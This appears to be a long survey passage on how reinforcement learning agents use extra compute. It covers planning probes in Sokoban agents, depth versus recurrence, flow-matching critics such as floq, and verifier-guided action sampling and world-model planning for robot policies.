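A higher success rate doesn't show what the network does during a thinking step. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of a DRC(3,3) agent with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also answer "never". The final probes had only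 160 parameters each, too few to work out a solution themselves, and they did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a plan, with connected arrows leading from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the plan after each tick in 1,000 episodes. The plan matched the agent's later behaviour more closely as the ticks went on. In individual levels, the plan's arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, and some routes changed after the first version turned out to be blocked.

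To test whether the agent acts on this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activations so that the probe would output "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. With edits to the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% for random edits of the same size. In the equivalent test for boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The ability to benefit from thinking steps also arose during training together with the plan. Across snapshots from the first 50 million steps, the more accurately the probes decoded the plan, the more additional medium levels the agent solved when given five extra thinking steps.

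Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on hard levels, where the edits worked less well. Editing a box's planned direction changed the agent's behaviour to match in 49.3% of cases, while editing the agent's own planned path did so in only 7.1%, so the plan for the boxes seems to matter most. They also found no sign that the network holds several complete plans and picks the one with the highest value, although they state this with low confidence. It is therefore unclear whether the process should be called "search", but both groups found that the plan improves with more passes.

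### Where to spend compute within a move

None of these experiments held inference compute fixed while varying the network's depth and width. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, did so. Their networks consist of L layers, each with E blocks called experts that run in parallel and add their outputs together. Each expert has width d, the number of values it stores per square. If one expert of width d takes C(d) operations, the work per move is approximately

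W ≈ L · E · C(d).

At a fixed W, adding layers requires using fewer or narrower experts. Anokhin and colleagues tried many combinations of L, E and d at each of three budgets for W. Judging by how many experts of equal width fit in a layer, the medium budget is about 4 times the small one and the large budget is about 15 times the medium one.

Each network had two versions, both trained for 50 million steps with three random seeds. The recurrent version carried its state from one move to the next, while the non-recurrent version started fresh on each move. Both made a single pass through their layers per move, without the repeated ticks of the original DRC. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 unfiltered test levels that each agent solved. For each depth, it uses the combination of experts and width that earned the highest reward in training.

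| Budget per move | State | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | carried | 86.0 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 86.1 | 79.0 |
| Small | reset | 3.2 | 30.5 | 59.6 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| Medium | carried | 93.2 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 93.4 | 88.7 |
| Medium | reset | 3.9 | 39.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 84.1 |
| Large | carried | 96.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 88.6 |
| Large | reset | 4.6 | 52.9 | 78.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 |

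Recurrent agents were at or near their best with 2 to 4 layers at every compute budget and got worse with more layers. Non-recurrent agents needed at least 8 layers, and under the large budget they were still improving at 16. The recurrent agent with the small budget solved 92.7% of levels, about as many as the best non-recurrent agent, which used more than 50 times as much compute per move. Carrying the state forward between moves takes almost no extra compute, and it lets a two-layer network apply 60 layers in sequence over 30 moves.

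Extra width and extra experts helped both kinds of agent at nearly every depth. With four layers, for example, the non-recurrent agent rose from 59.6% on the small budget to 78.5% on the large one. The split between width and number of experts mattered less. Among one-layer recurrent agents with the large budget, the average reward per level was 9.48 with one expert of width 1,024, 9.50 with four of width 512, and 9.00 with 208 of width 64. However, parallel compute could not replace depth in a network without memory. The one-layer non-recurrent agent stayed below 5% at all three budgets, presumably because a single layer passes information only between neighbouring squares.

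The gain from a larger budget shrinks as the success rate nears 100%. For the best recurrent agents, going from a small to a medium budget added about 2 percentage points per doubling of compute, and going from medium to large added about half a point.

Anokhin and colleagues also used probes like those of Bush and colleagues to compare two recurrent agents with the large budget. The four-layer agent had a more complete plan at the start of a level, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves. The two solved almost the same number of levels. Shallow recurrent agents seem to spread their planning over the opening moves, which works when those moves are harmless walking. The deeper network should have an advantage on levels that require a decisive push right away.

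Anokhin and colleagues repeated the small and medium budgets with a plainer convolutional block, because the recurrent agents may simply have had the better architecture, since the ConvLSTM is designed to carry memory. With the plainer block, the recurrent version differed only in one extra connection from the previous move, and recurrent agents again needed fewer layers. Another possible cause, which Anokhin and colleagues mention and which is harder to rule out, is that deep recurrent networks are slow to train. The results of Guez and colleagues give this some support, because their nine-layer agent started slowly and overtook DRC(3,3) on medium levels only later in a run of a billion steps. The best depth might therefore rise with training far longer than 50 million steps.

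The study shows how to divide a compute budget within one move among layers, experts and width. It does not cover extra thinking steps at test time, since every agent made exactly one pass per move. A direct test would compare, for example, a medium-budget agent that takes thinking steps with a large-budget agent that takes none, at the same total compute per level. The existing results can't replace this test, because Taufeeque and colleagues measured thinking steps on medium levels and Anokhin and colleagues measured network size on unfiltered levels.

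### When the number of steps is fixed in training

Such a test would also have to allow for how the agent was trained, because some agents can use only the number of steps they trained with. The agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) has this limit built in. It learns a model of the game and takes K − 1 imaginary steps in that model, usually 19, before each real move. At each imaginary step, it chooses a move to try and whether to jump back to the current position. The agent solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels after 50 million real steps, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. Its network receives a summary of the search so far as a list of 10A + K + 9 numbers, where A is the number of possible moves. Raising K from 20 to 40 would add 20 numbers to the list, which would then no longer fit the trained network's input.

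Other networks accept any number of steps but learn a procedure that works only near the number they were trained with. *DNCs Require More Planning Steps* (Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues, 2024) studied this in the differentiable neural computer, a recurrent network that can write to and read from a separate memory. It reads a problem, runs for a number of planning steps without new input, and then answers. A network trained with 10 planning steps to find the shortest path through a graph worked only with about 5 to 15 steps at test time, and more steps did not let it solve larger graphs.

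A second network used as many planning steps during training as the input had elements. Its accuracy was low until the number of steps reached a threshold close to the input size, then jumped and stayed high as Shamshoum and colleagues added more. It also handled graphs much larger than those in training, and took about as much compute to train as the 10-step network. On an easier recall task, 10 steps were enough and more steps added little.

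The stable network seems to finish its work and then hold the answer until it is due, whereas the 10-step network has the answer ready only around step 10. Even when the number of steps grew with the input, some random seeds produced networks that couldn't hold an answer. Shamshoum and colleagues repaired one such network on the recall task by training it a little further with a random number of extra steps. Adding the same average number of steps without randomness did not help.

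DRC agents were trained without forced thinking steps, yet they benefit from a few. This is probably because they already experience something similar when they walk in circles without moving any boxes, and because they must keep a usable plan over levels of very different lengths. These natural pauses are short, so long forced ones take the network into states it has rarely met. That would fit the slight drop in performance beyond 16 steps, though Taufeeque and colleagues did not test the explanation. On one level from outside the training set, their agent succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more, while another level needed 128.

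## Value functions in simulated control: more integration steps or a larger critic

The Sokoban agents repeat computation while they choose a move. Agents that control simulated robots can also repeat computation in their value function, called a critic. The critic predicts Q(s, a), the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Each later reward counts for slightly less, by a factor γ per time step. During training, the policy learns to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high Q.

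Recorded experience seldom shows the true value of an action, because the total depends on everything the policy does afterwards. Temporal-difference (TD) learning fills the gap with the critic's own estimate for the next state. After a step from state s to s′ with reward r, the training target is

y = r + γ · Q̄(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's action in s′ and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards y. If every step before the goal gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.995 and the copy estimates −100 for the next state, the target is −1 + 0.995 × (−100) = −100.5.

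These targets shift throughout training because the critic and the policy that produce them keep changing, and large critics often learn poorly from shifting targets. In *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), enlarging critics built as transformers, the architecture behind language models, reduced average success from 46% to 6% in one case. Using spare compute for a larger critic therefore won't necessarily produce a better one.

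### How floq computes a value

Agrawalla, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *floq*, replace the critic's single pass with several passes of one small network. They borrow flow matching, a method from image generation. As Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, explain, flow matching trains a network to output velocities that carry samples from a simple random distribution to a target distribution. In floq, only a single number z moves. It starts as random noise and ends as the value estimate. At step i, the network v receives the time i/K, the current z, the state and the action, and floq updates

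z ← z + (1/K) · v(i/K, z | s, a), for i = 0, 1, …, K − 1.

The final z is Q(s, a). This procedure is called numerical integration, and K is the number of integration steps. A larger K adds compute but no parameters, and the steps can't run in parallel because each depends on the result of the one before.

For training, floq draws a random starting point z₀ and a random time t between 0 and 1, and marks a point on the straight line from z₀ to the TD target y:

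z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · y.

The correct velocity at that point is the whole distance from start to target, so the loss is

[v(t, z_t | s, a) − (y − z₀)]².

Suppose that z₀ is −12 and the target is −100, a distance of −88. At t = 0.25 the point is −34, and training pushes the velocity there towards −88. With K = 8 integration steps, each step then moves the estimate by −11. Because t and z₀ are random, every part of the path gets its own training signal. The target y is the average result of integrating the slow copy of the network from eight random starting points.

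If the network ignores z and t and always outputs the same velocity, one step gives the same answer as eight. This happened in the first version of floq, which did no better than an ordinary critic. Agrawalla and colleagues fixed it by widening the range of starting points and giving the network richer encodings of z and t. The resulting paths curve slightly, so extra steps can change the answer. Too much curvature also hurts performance, because a few straight steps can't follow it.

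### Results on 50 tasks

The main test uses ten environments that Agrawalla and colleagues chose from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. Each environment has five tasks. Half of the environments involve movement, such as walking a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid through a maze, and half involve handling objects, such as moving cubes. The agents learn offline from a fixed set of recorded experience. The baseline, flow Q-learning (FQL), trains the same kind of policy with a single-pass critic. The table gives average success rates in percent, over three random seeds per task.

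| | Baseline, 1 million training steps | Baseline, 2 million | floq, one setting for all | floq, tuned per environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 tasks | 46 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 25 tasks in hard environments | 21 | 21 | 34 | 38 |

The paper's headline gain of nearly 1.8 times is the ratio of 38 to 21 in the hard environments; over all 50 tasks the ratio is about 1.3. An environment counts as hard if the baseline scores below 50%, which excludes those where there was little room to improve on the baseline. The tuned scores are also slightly inflated, because the tuning used one of the five tasks that make up each environment's score. The untuned version still beats the baseline by 9 points overall and 13 in the hard environments. Doubling the baseline's training length added only one point overall, so undertraining alone doesn't explain the gap.

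### When the critic runs

floq uses its critic only during training. The algorithm returns a one-step policy, and the trained agent chooses each action with one pass through that policy. The number of integration steps therefore has no effect on the compute per decision. When Agrawalla and colleagues match "inference compute", they count the layers that the critic runs to produce one value estimate, and those estimates are part of training. By the definition of inference FLOPs used for chess or Sokoban, floq and its baseline are equal at every K.

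The policy learns from a separate three-layer critic, which is trained to match the flow critic's estimates. Policy training needs the gradient of the value with respect to the action, and computing that through all K steps of the flow critic takes a lot of compute. As long as the TD targets used 8 steps, success depended little on how many steps produced the estimates for the smaller critic, so the extra steps matter mainly for the targets.

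Integration steps make training slower. On the large humanoid maze, 2 million training steps took about 14,000 seconds with the baseline, 24,000 with one integration step, 50,000 with 8 and 79,000 with 16. Across the four environments that Agrawalla and colleagues timed, training with 8 integration steps took 1.9 to 4.5 times as long as the baseline. Integration steps would add to the compute per decision only if the agent also used the critic when acting, for instance to choose among several sampled actions.

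### Eight steps against eight critics or 32 layers

To test whether other uses of the same compute would work as well, Agrawalla and colleagues first compared floq with an ensemble of separately trained critics whose predictions they averaged. Floq with eight integration steps and an ensemble of eight critics both use eight passes of a four-layer network per value estimate. Larger ensembles improved the baseline modestly, but even eight critics performed worse than floq.

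This match holds for one value estimate but not for a whole training update. floq averages each target over eight starting points, so with K = 8 one target takes 64 forward passes, compared with eight for the ensemble. But the ensemble runs a backward pass through all eight networks, while floq trains its network at a single random point on the path. The paper doesn't report total training FLOPs for either method.

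The second comparison was with residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to the output of the previous blocks. Like floq, they refine a result in stages, but each block has its own parameters and only the final output gets a training signal. Agrawalla and colleagues tried many combinations of block depth and number of blocks on two hard tasks, with up to 32 layers. The table shows the best success rate, in percent, at each size.

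| Critic | Layers per value estimate | Large humanoid maze | Giant ant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| Best residual network | 4 | 35 | 13 |
| Best residual network | 8 | 46 | 32 |
| Best residual network | 16 | 41 | 46 |
| Best residual network | 32 | 38 | 30 |
| floq, 8 steps | 32 | 52 | 70 |

At 32 layers, floq beat the best residual network by 14 points on one task and 40 on the other, with about an eighth of the parameters. With 4 steps, or 16 layers, floq reached 86% on the ant maze, while the best residual network of that depth reached 46%.

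The humanoid maze result is less decisive. An eight-layer residual network reached 46%, only 6 points below floq, with a quarter of the layers per estimate, and both figures have standard deviations of around 10 points over a few seeds. The residual networks also got worse when they grew from 16 to 32 layers, so the 32-layer match compares floq with a critic past its best size. If the critic's size can be chosen freely, floq should be compared with the best residual network of any size. That comparison still favours floq clearly on the ant maze but only weakly on the humanoid maze.

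### Where more steps stop helping

Agrawalla and colleagues also varied the number of integration steps, K, from 1 to 16. More steps generally helped, most of all on the hard mazes. Four steps were enough to beat the baseline in most environments, and returns diminished after that. On the giant ant maze, 8 and 16 steps did worse than 4, and success on its main task fell from 86% with 4 steps to 70% with 8.

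Agrawalla and colleagues suspect that the cause is overfitting. When the targets use too many steps, the TD errors often become unstable during training. They point out that residual networks also got worse with depth, so the problem may lie in TD learning itself. The best number of steps also depends on the task and the kind of training. When the agents continued to learn from new experience after offline training, the tuned value was 16 for the large humanoid maze and still 4 for the giant ant maze.

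A related critic saturates even earlier when judged only on prediction accuracy. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a flow critic that predicts the whole distribution of future reward for a fixed policy. Once the critic was trained, increasing the integration steps from two to eight or more raised its accuracy score only from −18.9 to −18.6 (higher is better).

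Part of floq's gain doesn't need extra steps. In one experiment, Agrawalla and colleagues trained the network only at t = 0 and ran it for a single step. The table compares this variant's success rates, in percent, with those of the baseline and the full method at its best K.

| Task | Baseline | One step, trained at t = 0 only | Full floq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium humanoid maze | 58 | 94 | 98 |
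| Large humanoid maze | 14 | 49 | 56 |
| Giant ant maze | 11 | 39 | 86 |
| Two cubes | 36 | 38 | 72 |

On the humanoid mazes, most of the improvement came from the new training objective. The one-step network has to predict the distance to the target from many starting points, and Agrawalla and colleagues think this gives it better internal features. On the ant maze and the cube task, more than half of the gain required the full method with several integration steps.

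### Why the extra steps help

A follow-up by Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, tests several explanations for why flow critics do better. The gain doesn't come from representing a distribution of possible rewards instead of an average. Changing floq's objective so that it learned the distribution lowered success from 52% to 30% on the large humanoid maze and from 86% to 74% on the giant ant maze, and made no difference on two other tasks. Raw capacity doesn't explain the gain either, since residual networks with a similar sequence of computations lack the same benefits.

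The training signal at every step matters, and so does its form. In another variant, the network predicted the final value instead of the velocity at each step. It still had several steps and a training signal for each, but its performance fell to about the level of a single-pass critic. The network learned to ignore z and predicted the value afresh at each step, so it behaved like an ensemble.

Velocity training gives later steps a way to correct earlier ones, which the follow-up calls test-time recovery. On the line from z₀ to y, the remaining distance is y − z_t and the remaining time is 1 − t, so a perfectly trained velocity is

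v = (y − z) / (1 − t).

If an error leaves the estimate z 10 too high, the velocity is lower by 10/(1 − t), which moves z back down. A perfect network would need only one step, but a real network makes errors that further steps can correct. In the original floq experiments, the estimates often overshot early on the path and then came back.

For imperfect networks, the follow-up assumes that the velocity falls by at least c/(1 − t) for each unit increase in z, with c between 0 and 1. An error δ at step k then shrinks by a factor 1 − c/(K − k), while a new error ξ adds ξ/K:

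δ_(k+1) ≤ (1 − c/(K − k)) · δ_k + ξ_k/K.

Adding these up over all steps gives a final error of at most a constant times K^(−c) times the largest single error. If c is 0.5, doubling K cuts this bound by about 29%. The proof also assumes that the velocity field is smooth and points inwards at the edges of its range. Agrawalla and colleagues argue that training from a wide range of starting points should produce such a field, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

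Their direct test of recovery showed that late integration steps can repair some early errors, but not reliably. They ran the first part of the integration with an outdated copy of the network, saved after 250,000 training steps, and the rest with the current one. When the outdated copy ran half of the integration steps, success rose from 72% to 82% on the cube task and from 45% to 47% on an ant football task, but fell from 98% to 63% on the medium humanoid maze. When it ran only a quarter of the steps, success on that maze fell to 43%.

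The evidence for a second mechanism is stronger. A critic must keep fitting new targets, and single-pass critics gradually lose this ability, known as plasticity. Agrawalla and colleagues trained critics offline for 500,000 steps, then froze all but the last two layers. Single-pass critics, including plain, residual and transformer networks, fell to near-zero success in almost all environments. Flow critics recovered to about their unfrozen level in all but one environment. A flow critic trained with a single integration step performed between the two.

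One possible explanation comes from a linear model, in which a flow critic's output is a weighted sum of what each step computes, and the weights depend on how strongly each step responds to z. Training can follow a new target by changing these weights while the features stay the same, whereas a single-pass critic must change its features. Consistent with this explanation, the flow critics' distinctive features appeared in further experiments only with TD learning, and not when the targets stayed nearly fixed.

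Flow critics may be most useful when training reuses the same data many times, because single-pass critics then tend to become unstable. On four hard tasks with up to 128 updates per new step of experience, flow critics often reached roughly twice the baseline's final success and needed about a fifth as much new experience. At the highest update rates, the single-pass critics occasionally caught up in final success, but they learned less stably.

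### Larger critics and other repeated networks

Better training may also make larger critics worthwhile. Dong and colleagues found that their large transformers failed because attention put nearly all its weight on a few inputs. They added a loss term that keeps the weights spread out, and success then rose by up to 43% from the smallest network to the largest. The earlier methods they compared, including floq, did not benefit from extra size.

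The floq group disputes how well TQL works. In its follow-up, a simple transformer critic without TQL's extra term scored 40% on the ant football task and 45% on the large humanoid maze, while the official TQL code scored 15% and 0%. Neither group compares a large transformer with a flow critic at equal compute, so the evidence doesn't show which is the better use of a larger training budget.

A repeated network can also work without a training signal at each step. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses one gated layer that runs up to ten times, keeping part of its previous state and replacing the rest at each step. The layer is used in policies as well as critics, so the extra steps add to the compute per action. With ten steps, the repeated layer solved 72.3% of the training tasks in a 4 × 5 version of the puzzle Lights Out,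 while a residual network with about twice the compute and five times the parameters solved 0.3%. On an easier task of carrying boxes to targets, both reached 99.7%.

The gains often peaked at five steps in the puzzle-like tasks and were marginal in maze navigation, where floq gained most. A repeated residual block didn't bring the same benefits, so the gates seem to matter. Ghugare and colleagues also trained a five-step agent on data collected by a one-step agent, and it performed far better than the one-step agent. Extra steps therefore helped the network learn more from the same experience, as they did in floq.

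When the repeated computation is in the policy, the agent can also stop early on easy decisions. The policy in *Looped Actor* (2026) repeats a block up to 16 times and decides in each state how many repetitions to use. On Sokoban-style levels, it matched a version that always ran 16 repetitions while using far fewer on average. Versions with a fixed limit of 4 or 8 did substantially worse. floq doesn't save computation this way because it uses the same number of steps for every target.

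*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic on the values of every subgoal of a long robot task at once, which gives it a richer training signal. The critic also makes a second pass that takes the first pass's estimates as input. Success rates were about the same as with a single pass, although the critic's errors were smaller and more stable. The second pass helped most on a task where four critic updates per step had made the single-pass critic much worse. The gain may be small partly because the subgoal targets already supply much of what the extra steps provide, and partly because both passes learn to predict the final value, a design that removed the benefit of integration in the floq follow-up.

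## Robot policies: more candidate actions or a better policy

The critics in floq score actions only during training. A robot can also run a scoring model while it acts, to choose among several movements its policy proposes. Most research on this uses vision-language-action (VLA) policies, networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and output movements for a robot arm. They learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. One action is usually seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one to open or close it. Many VLA policies output a chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy runs again.

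The policy's output is partly random, so the same image and instruction can produce different movements on different runs. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah sample several candidate action chunks from the policy, have the robot execute the one that a verifier scores highest, and repeat with a new image. This is best-of-N sampling, as used with language models, except that the robot chooses many times in one task and can't always undo a bad choice.

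### Action error with a perfect verifier

How much the loop can gain depends first on whether a good action is among the candidates. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, measured this on 1,000 situations from Bridge V2, a dataset of more than 40,000 recorded robot-arm trajectories. For each situation they generated 10,000 candidate actions and computed each one's error, the root-mean-square distance from the action in the demonstration. They then assumed an oracle verifier, which always picks the candidate with the smallest error. They compared three ways of generating candidates:

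- Random sampling draws every number in the action uniformly, without using the policy.
- Policy sampling runs the policy again for each candidate.
- Gaussian perturbation runs the policy four times, fits a bell curve to the four actions and draws all the candidates from it.

Policy sampling gave the lowest error, and Gaussian perturbation came very close with only four runs of the policy. For OpenVLA, an open VLA policy, the error fell by 59.3% at 10,000 samples. Across several policies, the error e roughly followed a power law in the number of samples k:

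log e ≈ log a + b · log k,

where a and b are fitted constants and b is negative. If the law held all the way from one sample to 10,000, the 59.3% fall would imply a b of about −0.1. Each doubling of the samples would then remove between 6% and 7% of the remaining error.

### From action error to completed tasks

A lower best-case error need not mean a higher success rate. The oracle picks the candidate closest to the right answer, which a robot doesn't have when it acts. With more than 100 uniformly random actions to choose from, the oracle's pick had a lower error than OpenVLA's single best prediction, yet nobody would expect random movements to complete a task. The measure mostly reflects how well the candidates cover the space of possible actions.

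A learned verifier recovers only part of the gain. Kwok and colleagues trained one with 7 billion parameters on 20 million pairs of actions, labelling the action closer to the demonstration as better. With 64 candidates from OpenVLA, the verifier cut the error by 21%, while the power law above predicts a cut of about a third with an oracle. An older value function, V-GPS, cut the error by 6% and did worse with more than 8 candidates. A larger set is more likely to contain a bad action that the scorer overrates.

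The error measure is also an imperfect guide to whether a robot will succeed. A demonstration shows only one of many good ways to do a task, so if a robot approaches a cup from the left when the demonstrator came from the right, the error will be large even if the robot picks up the cup. A tiny error in when the gripper closes can ruin the attempt. Because the error is measured in recorded situations, it also leaves out how one imperfect movement changes the next situation.

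In actual tasks, the full RoboMonkey system still beat OpenVLA alone:

| Test | OpenVLA | With RoboMonkey |
|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks like those in training | about 38.5% | 47.5% |
| Four real tasks with new objects or instructions | 35% | 60% |
| Ten long simulated tasks, both models fine-tuned | 49.8% | 56.5% |

The real-robot results come from 40 trials per method. In the first simulated test, Kwok and colleagues tried several numbers of candidate actions and reported the best result for each task, which probably overstates the system's performance slightly. The verifier did not improve performance on two of the ten long tasks.

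One way to avoid the mismatch is to train the verifier on task success. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, recorded a policy's own attempts at each task and trained a small network to predict from an action chunk whether the attempt would succeed. The network has about 845,000 parameters and chooses between only two candidates. In simulation, it raised the success rate from 78.8% to 82.3%, while picking one of the two at random gave 77.5%. On a real arm, successes rose from 67 to 101 out of 150 attempts. The drawback is that each task needs a separate verifier.

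### Verification or more policy training

In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026), much of the RoboMonkey team examined whether extra compute is better used for a verifier or for training the policy. VLA policies are sensitive to wording, so rephrasing an instruction can change the robot's movement even when the meaning stays the same. Their system, CoVer-VLA, therefore has another model rephrase the instruction several ways and samples actions for each version.

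With an oracle verifier, rewriting the instruction gave lower action error than sampling repeatedly from one instruction or Gaussian perturbation. Sampling several actions for each of several rewrites worked better still. Kwok and colleagues fitted the same power law to compute as well, with total inference FLOPs C in place of the number of candidates:

log e ≈ log a + b · log C.

By this law, each doubling of inference FLOPs removes a constant percentage of the remaining error. With the learned verifier choosing the action, the percentage fell as candidates were added. The error of the chosen action was 0.166 with one candidate, 0.155 with two, 0.149 with four and 0.147 with sixteen. The first doubling removed nearly 7% of the error, and the last two together removed little more than 1%.

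The comparison with training used π0, an open VLA policy. One method fine-tuned π0 on Bridge V2 with 16 times as much instruction data, made by rephrasing the instructions. The other left π0 unchanged and trained a 1-billion-parameter verifier on the same recordings, also with 16-fold rephrasing. At each decision, the second method used 8 rewrites of the instruction with 5 actions each and an ensemble of 3 verifiers. The tests used simulated tasks with deliberately awkward instructions.

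| System | Training FLOPs | Candidates per decision | Success, familiar tasks | Success, new objects and clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 trained on rephrased data | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with verifier | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 40 | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Both | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 40 | 65.5% | 62.0% |

The training figures in the last two rows include both the policy's FLOPs and the verifier's 1.3 × 10²⁰. The paper's headline gains of 22 and 13 points compare the last row with the second. The verifier alone gained 13 and 12 points over extra policy training alone.

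Both sides had the same training data and policy architecture, but their training and inference FLOPs differed. The verifier side used about a third as much training compute, but it generated and scored 40 candidates at every decision, while the other side ran the policy once. "Scaling policy learning" here means more training data for a network of unchanged size, so the result favours verification over data augmentation but doesn't show how a larger policy would do. The awkward instructions also suit a method that rewrites them. Choosing a rewrite at random, without a verifier, gave 42.3% and 28.7%, no real improvement on plain π0.

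A verifier can also fail when the policy changes. The RoboMonkey verifier was trained on OpenVLA's actions, and when Kwok and colleagues paired it with π0, success on the familiar tasks fell to 7.5%. They attribute the drop both to this mismatch and to the verifier scoring single steps, which breaks up π0's action chunks.

Sampling extra candidates can also produce training data for a better policy. Zhang and Shah fine-tuned their policy on the successful attempts that their verifier had guided, which improved it by 10% on average in simulation. On real robots, the gain was within 5% of that from human demonstrations. The fine-tuned policy keeps this benefit even when it samples only one action.

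### Reaction time and the cost of a candidate

A chess program that computes for longer slows the game, but a robot arm that waits too long may stop mid-movement or act on an outdated image. If the robot executes H actions from each chunk at f actions per second, it has H/f seconds to prepare the next chunk. Hsieh and colleagues execute 8 actions per chunk at 15 per second on their real arm, which leaves about 0.53 seconds. Executing more actions from each chunk allows more time, but the robot moves for longer without correcting itself.

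Generating candidates in a batch takes much less time than generating them one after another. The table gives the time in milliseconds that each policy takes to generate candidates, excluding scoring. The timings come from the two Kwok papers and were measured on different hardware and software, so they show how time grows with the number of candidates but don't support ranking the policies by speed.

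| Candidates | OpenVLA, one at a time | OpenVLA, batched | π0, batched | π0.5, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 130 | 344 | 56 |
| 4 | 610 | 280 | 374 | 138 |
| 16 | 2,400 | 720 | 523 | 445 |
| 32 | 4,900 | 1,300 | 748 | 865 |

CoVer's scoring adds about 8 ms, so 16 candidates from π0.5, a newer version of π0, would fit into 0.53 seconds, but 32 would not. A larger policy that took ten times as long as π0.5 to produce a single action would also exceed that limit. RoboMonkey needs about 650 ms for 16 candidates, even with Gaussian perturbation, because its verifier is a large model. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that RoboMonkey may not suit tasks that need fast control.

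Batching shortens the delay but leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Sharing removes arithmetic. All candidates at one decision depend on the same image and instruction, so the system can encode these once. If encoding takes P, generating one action from the encoding takes A, and scoring it takes V, then K candidates take

P + K · (A + V)

instead of K · (P + A + V). Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RoVer*, timed this for a verifier with 0.2 billion parameters. Scoring 10 candidates took 414 ms without sharing and 93 ms with it, and 1,000 candidates took 41.5 seconds and 5.7 seconds. The timings fit an encoding time of about 35 ms plus 6 ms per candidate.

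Some systems do the slow computation once, before the robot moves. CoVer-VLA takes about 11 seconds to generate its rephrased instructions. Zhang and Shah use a vision-language model to draw the gripper's intended path on the first image, then score each candidate by its distance from that path in less than a millisecond. Running a large model at every decision is much slower. When Hsieh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra as verifiers, the median time per decision was 27.7 and 7.4 seconds, against 0.72 seconds for their small network, and neither model achieved a higher success rate.

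Because candidates share P, an extra one adds only A + V, while a larger policy usually raises both P and A. With a small verifier, extra candidates therefore take little compute. The CoVer error figures suggest that they stop being useful at around four, well below the number that the deadline allows.

### Planning with a learned world model

Some robots plan with a world model, a network that predicts how an action will change a situation. Their planners mostly use the cross-entropy method, which draws a few hundred random action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, and draws the next batch around those. A full budget is typically 30 rounds of 300 sequences, or 9,000 per plan.

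In *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested how far this budget can shrink. For each of 16 combinations of world model and task, they ran small budgets and the full budget on the same starting situations. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into place, moving cubes and navigating between rooms. They accepted the first small budget that had at least a 95% estimated probability of lowering the success rate by no more than 2 points, then tested it on 100 new episodes.

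The accepted budgets averaged 30% of the full budget and ranged from 3.3% to 80%. In 14 of the 16 cases, success was at most 2 points below full planning. The largest loss was 6 points, on the block-pushing task. With 100 episodes per case, differences of a few points could be chance, but the cases varied too much for one budget to suit them all. More planning sometimes looked harmful. One model reached its target in 85% of episodes with the full budget and in 100% with 3.3% of it.

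Li and colleagues also found that, on block pushing, searches of 8 rounds and 30 rounds each succeeded in 96 of 100 episodes, although their first actions differed every time. Distance from a reference action is thus a poor guide to success in planning too.

How much search a robot needs depends on where the search starts. INTACT, the model in that experiment, has a trained network that proposes an action directly, and it succeeded in 83% of episodes without any search. Searching 384 sequences around the proposal raised success to 88%, and searching 2,400 raised it to 96%. Searching 9,000 sequences without the proposal reached only 92%. Better training of the proposing network therefore replaced a large amount of search.

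The budgets count sequences, and the number of sequences is proportional to FLOPs only if all the compute goes into evaluating them. In one case, cutting the number of sequences 15-fold, from 9,000 to 600, cut the planning time per episode only about 3-fold, from 34.3 to 10.9 seconds. Part of the fixed work is avoidable because these planners re-encode the same image and goal in every round. Encoding them once made one 30-round planner 2.45 times as fast without changing its choices.

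### Policy size at equal compute

None of these studies trains one policy, or one world model, at several sizes and compares the sizes at equal inference FLOPs, as Neumann and Gros did for Connect Four. The nearest evidence comes from comparing different policies with and without sampling. Dai and colleagues added their verifier to three policies on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row:

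| Policy | Average tasks completed, one action | With candidates and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| Dita | 3.61 | 3.84 |
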